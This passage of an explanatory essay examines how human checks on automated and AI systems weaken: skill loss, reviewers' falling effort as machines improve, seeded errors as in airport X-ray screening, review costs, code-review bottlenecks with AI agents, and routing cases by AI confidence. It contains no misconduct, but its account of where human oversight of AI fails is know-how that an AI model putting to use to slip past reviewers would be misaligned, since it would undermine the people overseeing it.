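The corresponding rule for American airline pilots is narrower, requiring three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This mainly maintains handling, the part of the skill that lasts better according to Casner and colleagues. Three landings involve little of the navigation and planning that a pilot needs when the automation fails in mid-flight.

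In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

Hospitals have no comparable rule for AI, but doctors have proposed some. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say their Polish study was designed to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

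The separate audits are a good idea whatever caused the fall in detection in Poland, since nobody would have noticed it from the results with AI. The case for switching the AI off is weaker, because the Polish centres already did this on many days, and detection fell on those days. Practice without AI may also need feedback, so that doctors find out what they missed.

### Simulators or live work

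A simulator lets an operator rehearse a cooling failure every morning, though she may never see a real one in her career. She can make mistakes safely, repeat the exercise and find out at once what she did wrong. Simulation is often the only acceptable way to train for rare and dangerous faults. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills.

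But a simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of, and trainees usually expect something to go wrong. Live work covers a wider range of cases, including odd ones that nobody would think to simulate. However, practicing on live work gives worse or slower results when the machine is better or faster than the person, and in medicine the patient bears part of the risk. A doctor who switches off the software for practice may miss an adenoma that the software would have found.

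Simulators are better for practising how to diagnose rare failures, and some unaided live work is probably needed to keep people familiar with ordinary cases. The reactor rules combine the two. Where people review a machine's output, a hospital or software company can reduce the risk of them losing the skill by having them decide before they see the machine's answer. They then get practice and feedback, and the machine can still catch what they missed. This takes longer than checking an answer already on the screen.

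Hours spent in a simulator or at work don't prove that someone can still do the job. Gan and Gan want organisations to test people without the checker, on new cases whose correct answers are known. These could include the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose for keeping reviewers alert, but the test must also include cases without errors, to count false alarms.

Such tests have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, an organisation can tell whether its staff catch about half of all errors or about 90%, but it can't reliably detect the loss from a single period in Gan and Gan's example. To notice a slow decline early enough, it would have to test people repeatedly over longer intervals or pool the results of several reviewers.

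## Why people check less as machines improve

Even a reviewer who has kept her skill and doesn't have approval fatigue needs a reason to check carefully, and that reason weakens as the machine improves. If a machine gets one invoice in ten wrong, a clerk who reads 100 invoices closely will have about ten errors to correct. If it gets one in 100 wrong, she will have about one, but the reading will take just as long.

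### The contracting paradox

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School worked out how this affects pay. They found that a company must pay more to get people to check a machine as it becomes more accurate, and they called this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate the problem in a simple model in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

The machine makes an error with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The function *c*(*e*) measures the burden of that effort on her in time and tedium. The company can't see her effort, so it pays her a bonus *b* whenever the final output is correct.

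The output is wrong only if the machine errs and the worker misses the error, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Her expected gain is therefore

*b* × [1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))] − *c*(*e*).

A little more effort raises her chance of the bonus at the rate *p* *q*′(*e*), where *q*′(*e*) is the rate at which effort improves detection. It also raises her costs at the rate *c*′(*e*). She adds effort until the gain and the cost balance:

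*p* *q*′(*e*) *b* = *c*′(*e*).

To keep her effort the same when *p* halves, the company has to double *b*.

For example, suppose *q*(*e*) = *e*, so that an effort of 0.8 catches 80% of errors, and effort costs the worker *c*(*e*) = 2*e*² dollars. Then *q*′(*e*) is 1 and *c*′(*e*) is 4*e*, so an effort of 0.8 requires a bonus of 3.2/*p* dollars, which is $32 if the machine errs in 10% of cases and $320 if it errs in 1%. The effort costs the worker $1.28 in both cases.

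The company also pays the bonus almost every time. With the machine that errs 1% of the time, a worker who checks nothing still collects it in 99% of cases, while a careful one collects it in 99.8%. Because the difference is so small, the bonus has to be very large to make checking worthwhile for her.

If the company leaves the bonus at $32 when the machine improves from 10% errors to 1%, her best choice of effort falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and she catches only 8% of errors. Wrong results still fall from 2% of cases to 0.92%, but they would have fallen to 0.2% if she had kept her effort at 0.8.

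Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, lists three ways a company might rationally respond when people check AI less as it improves. It could delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

The example can produce the last response, though it sounds perverse. Suppose each uncorrected error costs $10,000 and full effort catches every error. With the 10% machine, the company gets full effort from the worker by paying a bonus of $40 a case. With the 1% machine, full effort requires $400 a case. The cheapest option is then to check nothing and lose an average of $100 a case, so the company does better with the worse machine. This result holds only if the worker can catch more than about 94% of errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, though they weren't working for a bonus of this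 kind.

### Fines and confirmed catches

The bill grows this way because the company pays for correct output and can't fine the worker for mistakes. If it could fine her, it could pay her $1.92 per case and charge her $320 per wrong result. She would have the same incentive to make an effort of 0.8, and the company would pay an average of $1.28 a case after fines, exactly what the effort costs her. But one fine would equal her pay for about 167 cases, so few people would take the job.

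Losing a well-paid job works much like a fine, so salaried staff may check more carefully than the model predicts, at least if their employer finds out about the errors they miss. The model also leaves out professional pride.

Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rewards for accuracy don't solve the problem. If the worker is indifferent to risk and her pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the minimum expected payment grows in proportion to 1/*p*. For other schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, the minimum they derive grows more slowly but still without limit. Random spot checks don't help either, because the output is usually right whether or not the worker looked at it.

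A company can avoid the growing bill by paying for each confirmed catch, meaning a machine error that the worker corrected. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, the bonus per catch still has to be $320, but a worker with an effort of 0.8 earns it in only 0.8% of cases, an average of $2.56 a case. If the machine errs in 10% of cases, she earns $32 in 8% of cases, which also averages $2.56.

Paying a bonus for each error caught requires proof of every catch. An accounts clerk can compare an invoice with the original order, but a radiologist who disagrees with the software may wait months to find out who was right. With the 1% machine, a worker would also wait 125 cases on average between bonuses, and might want higher pay to make up for the uneven income.

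### Seeding known errors

A company can have the proof ready by adding known errors to the work. Suppose it adds them to 5% of cases, on top of the 1% that the machine gets wrong. Then 6% of cases contain an error, and the bonus for a correct result falls from $320 to about $53, though the company still pays it nearly every time.

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to pay a bonus only when the worker corrects a seeded error. If the company seeds a share *ρ* of cases, a worker who is indifferent to risk chooses her effort where

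*ρ* *q*′(*e*) *b* = *c*′(*e*).

The machine's error rate no longer appears in the condition, so the bonus doesn't have to rise as the machine improves. With seeds in 5% of cases, the bonus in the example is $64. The worker earns it in 4% of cases, so it again averages $2.56 per case.

The table compares the ways of paying for an effort of 0.8.

| What earns the bonus | Bonus at 10% errors | Average pay per case | Bonus at 1% errors | Average pay per case |
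|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | $32 | $31.36 | $320 | $319.36 |
| Correct output, with 5% seeds added | $21.33 | $20.69 | $53.33 | $52.69 |
| Confirmed catch of a real error | $32 | $2.56 | $320 | $2.56 |
| Catch of a seeded error, with 5% seeds | $64 | $2.56 | $64 | $2.56 |

The table leaves out the cost of making the seeds and the time people spend checking them. The company must also remove any seeds the worker misses before anyone uses the results. In 1,000 cases with 50 seeds, a worker who catches 80% of the seeds would miss ten, which is as many errors as the machine with a 1% error rate makes by itself.

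Seeding also fails if workers can recognise the seeds. If every seeded invoice has a wrong total, a clerk will check the totals and ignore the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest making seeds by altering the machine's answers or by reusing real errors that people have already corrected. Real errors look more natural, but a company needs a stock of them, and a very good machine makes few new ones.

These results are theoretical. Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations, one using a survey from after the 2020 US election and the other using protein data. The method, which also selects which cases people should label, produced equally precise estimates for about 80% less money in the first simulation and 70% less in the second. But the simulated workers responded to bonuses exactly as assumed in the model, so the experiments don't show how real workers would respond.

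### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. As officers check X-ray images of bags, a system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent's 1964 discussion of it, which was about radar operators and industrial inspectors.

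Real bombs are extremely rare, so officers would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. With the false images, officers have something to find and learn when they have missed it. Airports also use the results to measure detection, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. Judging individual officers takes a lot of data, so *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and drawing on a large library of images representative of real threats. Otherwise an officer may score badly just because the system showed him harder images.

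The false images don't stop attention from declining. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study at airport checkpoints in which officers with a high workload began to miss more of these images after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. Some of the images also look artificial, a problem that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied with security officers in a simulated screening task. An officer who learns to spot badly inserted images may score well without getting better at finding bombs.

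Airports show that seeding is practical on a large scale and reveals changes in detection. It is much harder to measure whether seeding helps officers find more real bombs, because real bombs are so rare. The airport evidence concerns attention and measurement, so it doesn't test the bonuses that Yin and colleagues propose.

### Making checks easier and more selective

A company can also reduce the effort a check requires. Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier, including AI tools that help people audit other AI, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the worked example, halving the cost of effort halves the bonus.

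Companies would save far more if workers knew where the machine was likely to fail. Suppose the machine with a 1% error rate makes all its errors in one recognisable tenth of cases. It is then wrong in 10% of those cases, and the worker can skip the rest. A $32 bonus on the risky cases is enough, which averages about $3 over all cases instead of $319. This is why Knowledge at Wharton advises companies to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

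The saving depends on identifying the risky cases correctly, since people won't catch errors in the cases they skip. Machines aren't always reliable at detecting when they need help, as the robotaxis and AI agents showed. People with long experience of a machine may do better, but an update can change where it fails.

### Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters

The contracting paradox describes an ideally rational worker. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reported an early test of the same concern with 181 professional recruiters. Each had to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

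He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, practised with it and could earn up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. These figures combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

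| Help from AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs did worse because they made less effort. The evidence for less effort is fairly good. The difference in time is much too large to be chance, although the number of clicks didn't differ clearly. The evidence for worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52), and the gap on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence was at the edge of statistical significance.

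The time recruiters spent on each application also doesn't quite fit the idea that a good AI makes people less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, while the weaker AI made recruiters spend longer.

A more basic objection, from Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, is that more independent checking made the results worse on this task. Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate would have scored 85% if they had followed it, so their own judgement lowered their scores by about ten points. Those with the perfect AI knew that it was almost always right, but still overruled it often enough to get about 15% of decisions wrong.

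Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read "well" and "some". The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the experiment were repeated, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

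### Other experiments on effort and trust

Later experiments support the claim about effort but show it is only part of the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

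Wharton describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Moehring and colleagues. Radiologists with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, even though the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They responded to the AI, but not enough. They also overlooked that it often used the same information they did, so they treated its agreement as stronger evidence than it was. A bonus for effort wouldn't necessarily correct that mistake.

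*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much of people's overreliance on AI to incentives that don't reward checking. It reports that dynamic bonuses, which vary, improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks, and they could make people rely less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

### Leaving people the final say

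A company may be able to motivate people by giving them authority instead of a larger bonus, according to a theoretical model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020). In the model, a worker and an AI each try to find out which of several projects is best, and the company decides in advance which of them has the final say.

If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI finds no answer. If she has the final say, it also matters when the AI finds one, because she can choose a project she prefers. She therefore works at least as hard when she is in charge, but in both arrangements she works less as the AI improves.

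Suppose the AI finds the company's best project half the time. The company gets 90% as much from the worker's favourite project as from its own, and she gets half as much from the company's favourite as from hers. Under the model's simple formula for the cost of effort, she manages to work out the projects' value 75% of the time when she is in charge and 50% of the time when the AI is. The company gets 80% of the best possible result with her in charge and 72.5% with the AI in charge. If the AI finds the best project 90% of the time, the company does slightly better with the AI in charge.

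In the model of Athey and colleagues, the worker makes the extra effort out of self-interest, because authority lets her pick the project she likes. If she and the company wanted exactly the same thing, authority wouldn't change her effort. Real people may also work harder because they feel responsible. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* cites earlier research in which employees with authority were more motivated to gather information, but the model doesn't test this for people who work with AI.

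The argument doesn't apply to every human in the loop. An approver can only veto a project, so they lack the choice between projects that motivates the worker here. Some odd designs can also make sense under the model. A company might deliberately use a less reliable AI, or one that recommends projects the worker dislikes, because she will then work harder to avoid relying on it.

### When workers overestimate the machine

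In the models so far, people know how good the machine is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which they don't. A worker has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. She sets up each project, the AI attempts it, and she then decides how long to spend checking and correcting the result.

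If a person judges the AI correctly, a better one never reduces her output, because she can safely spend less time on each project and take on more of them. If she overestimates it by enough, she checks too little, and a larger AI can then reduce the number of successes, even below what she would achieve alone.

Suppose a worker needs an hour to set up each project, and an hour of checking gives her a 63% chance of correcting a bad result. Working alone for 100 hours, she completes about 32 projects successfully. With an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, she can complete about 36 successfully if she knows its success rate. If she thinks it succeeds half the time, she checks nothing and starts 100 projects, of which 20 succeed.

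A bonus for success wouldn't help while the worker in this example holds the wrong belief, because she isn't avoiding work. Qi and Wang recommend correcting workers' beliefs, or making workers bear part of the cost of running the AI so that they start fewer projects and check each one longer. Underestimating the AI does less damage, because output still rises as the AI improves, though more slowly. Underestimation can even increase a company's profit, since a sceptical worker checks more and runs the AI less often.

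Correct beliefs don't guarantee careful checking, however. If the AI really did succeed half the time, the best policy in the example would be to check nothing and complete 50 projects, because a worker whose project fails loses only the time she spent on it. The model therefore suits drafting advertisements better than checking drug doses, where one missed error could outweigh all the extra output.

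In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) use another theoretical model to show that more AI assistance can reduce productivity even when people choose their effort rationally, for example because it affects how their skills develop.

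## What a human step costs in money, time and output

The drawbacks of human review can outweigh its benefits, even when the reviewer is careful. She has to be paid, and work waits while she checks it. Review also limits output, because a team that can check 300 cases a day can't finish more than 300. Reviewers also overturn some decisions that the machine got right.

### When a check pays for itself

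A check is worth its price when

error probability × detection rate × loss avoided > wages + delay + cost of wrong rejections

Suppose a machine gets 1% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error she catches saves $500. A check is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 = $2.50. If it takes two minutes and she earns $60 an hour, it costs $2 in wages.

That leaves 50 cents for everything else. If she wrongly rejects one correct decision in 100, and each of these costs $50 to sort out, that uses up the 50 cents. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.5%, the check is worth only $1.25 and no longer covers its cost, even though the reviewer is as good as before. Counting wages alone, the check breaks even when the machine's error rate is 0.8%.

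The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a hospital's software gets one dose in 10,000 wrong and each error costs $50,000, the same two-minute check is again worth $2.50, so the hospital should still consider it. The result depends just as much on the detection rate, which few organisations know. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved, the check in the first example is worth 68 cents, and an error would have to cost about $1,470 for the check to pay for itself.

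A reviewer's time can also be worth more than her wage. If more cases are waiting than she can handle, spending two minutes on one delays another. If the other case would have earned the company $5, checking the first has to be worth at least $5.

The rule counts only the errors a check catches. An organisation may have other reasons to pay for the check, such as keeping staff in practice or obeying a law. It may also care more about one disaster than about many small losses with the same total, but an average treats the two the same.

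### Metro trains with and without staff on board

A metro line's wage bill depends partly on whether its trains still carry staff. On many automated lines, a driver sits in the cab, closes the doors and starts the train, while software controls speed and braking. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway normally drive themselves but carry an attendant, who closes the doors and can drive if the automation fails. Other lines, such as line 14 of the Paris Métro, run with no staff on board.

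Using a survey covering 23 lines and earlier data, *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) estimated that unattended operation reduced staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages depended on whether the remaining staff were paid more. Unattended lines cost more to build, and the few figures available suggested a return of about 10% to 15% on the investment in automation.

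The range is wide, probably in part because operators differ in how many staff they add back in stations and control rooms. Unattended lines also tend to be newer, so better equipment may explain some of the difference. Operators also have to replace the driver's lookout, usually with platform doors or sensors that detect people on the track.

A driver on every train also limits output. If a round trip takes an hour, running a train every four minutes requires 15 trains and at least 15 drivers on duty, and running one every two minutes doubles both numbers. Without staff on board, the operator can run twice as many trains of half the length and hire no extra drivers. Putting an attendant on every train removes this advantage as fully as a driver would, even if the attendant never touches the controls.

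### The speed limit

Suppose human steps take a share *h* of the time a process originally needed, and a machine makes the rest *k* times faster. The whole process then runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. With *h* = 10% and *k* = 50, the process runs about 8.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine couldn't make it more than 10 times faster, because the human tenth remains.

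The table shows what happens if one thing changes in this example.

| Change | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 times the original |
| The machine becomes twice as fast again | 9.2 times |
| The human steps take half as long | 14.7 times |
| The human steps take 50% longer | 6.0 times |

A company in this position gains far more from shortening the review than from buying a faster machine. The last row matters because human steps often get longer once the machine produces more work to check. *h* includes the time a case spends in a queue, such as when a robotaxi waits for an answer.

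This formula describes how long one case takes. The limit on output is a separate problem, which a team can address by hiring. A second reviewer doubles the number of cases the team can check in a day, but each check still takes as long as before.

### One company that doubled its pull requests

Software companies are a good place to measure how a human step affects spending, time and output, because their tools record every stage of the work. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague may review before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

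*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects, so most firms should expect a smaller increase.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap between 2.09 and 1.46 reflects company-wide changes that the researchers couldn't attribute to each developer's own use of AI, and has little to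 do with slow reviewers.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company dealt with this mostly by reviewing less.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

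If volume tripled while the share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on comments for the same 39%, with reviewers working at the same pace, a rough estimate is that its output could have grown about 1.7 times instead of 3.1.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author in the same month, though they didn't go through more rounds of review. Among all merged pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 at the peak and still more than about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more of the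 work skipped this review queue.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, about the cost of 20 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour.

When the company dropped reviews, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the dropped reviews may therefore not have been worth their cost. But these measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands becomes expensive only when somebody has to change it.

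### Reviews elsewhere

Reviewers at other organisations also seem to have less attention to give each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted work and to 46% for other code. Code written without AI is also getting less attention, perhaps because the same people review both.

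The delay is less consistent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, even though four of the five agents studied drew more comments. A likely reason is that people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks. He and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing changes of the same size. Some agent pull requests may also merge faster because they receive less scrutiny. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person and an AI produced together were closed without explicit review.

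### More code, but little more software

Pull requests are only a step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. After three generations of AI tools, the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, had risen by 180%, while the number of projects had risen by 50% and releases by only 30%.

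Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak link, meaning that human steps hold back the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula that economists usually use for this, if both kinds of effort start with equal weight, output is

(0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

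where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would increase it by 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but they show how a large increase in coding could produce an increase in releases of roughly the size observed.

Figures in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* suggest that review can't account for most of the gap between growth in code and growth in releases. With agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Developers normally open a pull request before anyone reviews it, so the largest drop, from 741% to 65%, comes before review. AI may write longer code for the same job, or developers may throw much of it away. Review contributes to the smaller drop, from 65%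 to 20%, along with testing, security checks and decisions about when to publish.

Customer demand may be another limit, and faster reviewers wouldn't change it. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

The strongest case against review comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after they introduced agents, but their rate of completing tasks and product features didn't change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Chen and Stratton conclude that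 "code review becomes the bottleneck."

The longer wait can't explain the flat output by itself. If 100 pull requests enter the queue each week and 100 leave it, the company finishes the same amount whether each one waits seven days or ten. Rework and reviewing explain more, because both take time away from building features. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, as Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) also reports, and the share of employees who review code grew by 14%. So review probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though the companies may also have needed more code to finish the same task.

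Many of these companies had adopted agents only recently and were still working out how to use them. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code gets better and needs less checking, but their data didn't yet show this. He's company reached its target by reviewing less. That is quicker than waiting for better code but may be more expensive in the end.

### When people make the result worse

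The break-even rule treats wrong rejections as an expense, but they can also cancel the benefit of the check altogether. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the share of errors a person corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. She improves accuracy only if

*p* *d* > (1 − *p*) *f*.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, she can overturn up to 5.6% of its correct decisions before she does more harm than good. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. A reviewer who keeps overturning correct decisions at the same rate can therefore start to lower accuracy when the AI improves. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were well past their limit, since they would have done better by following the AI.

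*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

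These examples fit the general pattern, in which combining people and AI tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This is presumably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the AI is probably the better of the two more often now. However, comparing the combination with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because an organisation can choose the better one only if it knows in advance which it is.

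The loss was much larger in a later trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Participants often left out important details or didn't take up the models' correct suggestions. They were laypeople looking for advice, so the result is weak evidence about expert reviewers, but it shows that a model's score on its own can be a poor predictor of how well people do with its help. Moehring's study of radiologists showed that expertise doesn't guarantee a gain either.

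### Sending people only some cases

A system can send a person only the cases that are likely enough to be wrong to justify a check. Engineers call this a reject option, because the machine does not decide those cases by itself. The best rule for choosing them, which goes back to Chow, is to apply the break-even rule to each case separately. In the first example, with wages as the only cost, a person should check every case with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong.

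Checking every case from the machine with a 0.5% error rate loses 75 cents a case. If a warning signal picked out a tenth of the cases, and these contained 80% of the errors, their error rate would be 4% and a $2 check on each would be worth $10. Checking the other nine-tenths would be worth only about 28 cents a case. The checks would break even if the chosen tenth contained just 16% of the errors, compared with 10% in a random tenth.

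This makes selective review cheap but doesn't make the process safe. Even with the good signal, 60% of the errors get through, because a fifth never reach the reviewer and she misses half of the rest.

Breast screening is a successful example. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every image. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, and only those with the highest scores got a second reader. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group without AI. They could also see the places the software had marked, so the choice of which examinations got a second reader doesn't by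 itself explain the extra cancers. A radiologist still read every image, so a patient whose cancer got a low score lost only the second reading.

Most companies want to go further and let the machine finish the easy cases alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to work out how much review that requires. They come mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers below a certain confidence go to a clinician, and the rest stand. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

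*c* *a* + (1 − *c*) *a*ₕ,

where *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. If a review takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, that costs $7,840 per 1,000 cases for GPT-5.4 and $5,920 for Claude Sonnet 5.

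The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 ranked the right one higher about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Neither result is impressive, since chance would give 50%. Of the answers accepted without review, about 84% of Sonnet 5's and 78% of GPT-5.4's were right. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well they ranked their answers, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a system's accuracy about how well it can select cases for review.

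In the qualification test, Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where even a cautious estimate had to reach 76%. The central estimates were therefore higher, at 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5.

No clinician reviewed any cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right. GPT-5.4 would stop qualifying if they got fewer than about 80.5% right, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify at a rate as low as 67.7%. The reviewed cases were hard for the machine and may be hard for people too, so human accuracy is the part of the calculation that most needs measuring.

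The comparison is also sensitive to the exact target. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. Yet people had to review 61.9% of cases for Qwen and only 33.9% for MiniMax, because the lowest threshold that worked for Qwen far exceeded the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five levels of confidence, none of which gave a usable threshold, so it met the target only when people reviewed every case. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the method added a five-point safety margin and so aimed for 90%, the level reviewers were assumed to achieve.

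Reviewers can sort work by an AI's stated confidence, but in longer tasks agents often go wrong without any sign of doubt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in only 31% of the runs, so a company that relied on those flags to call a person would have left more than two-thirds of these failures unreviewed. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the runs, and a study of failures alone can't show how many false alarms such flags would raise in successful runs.

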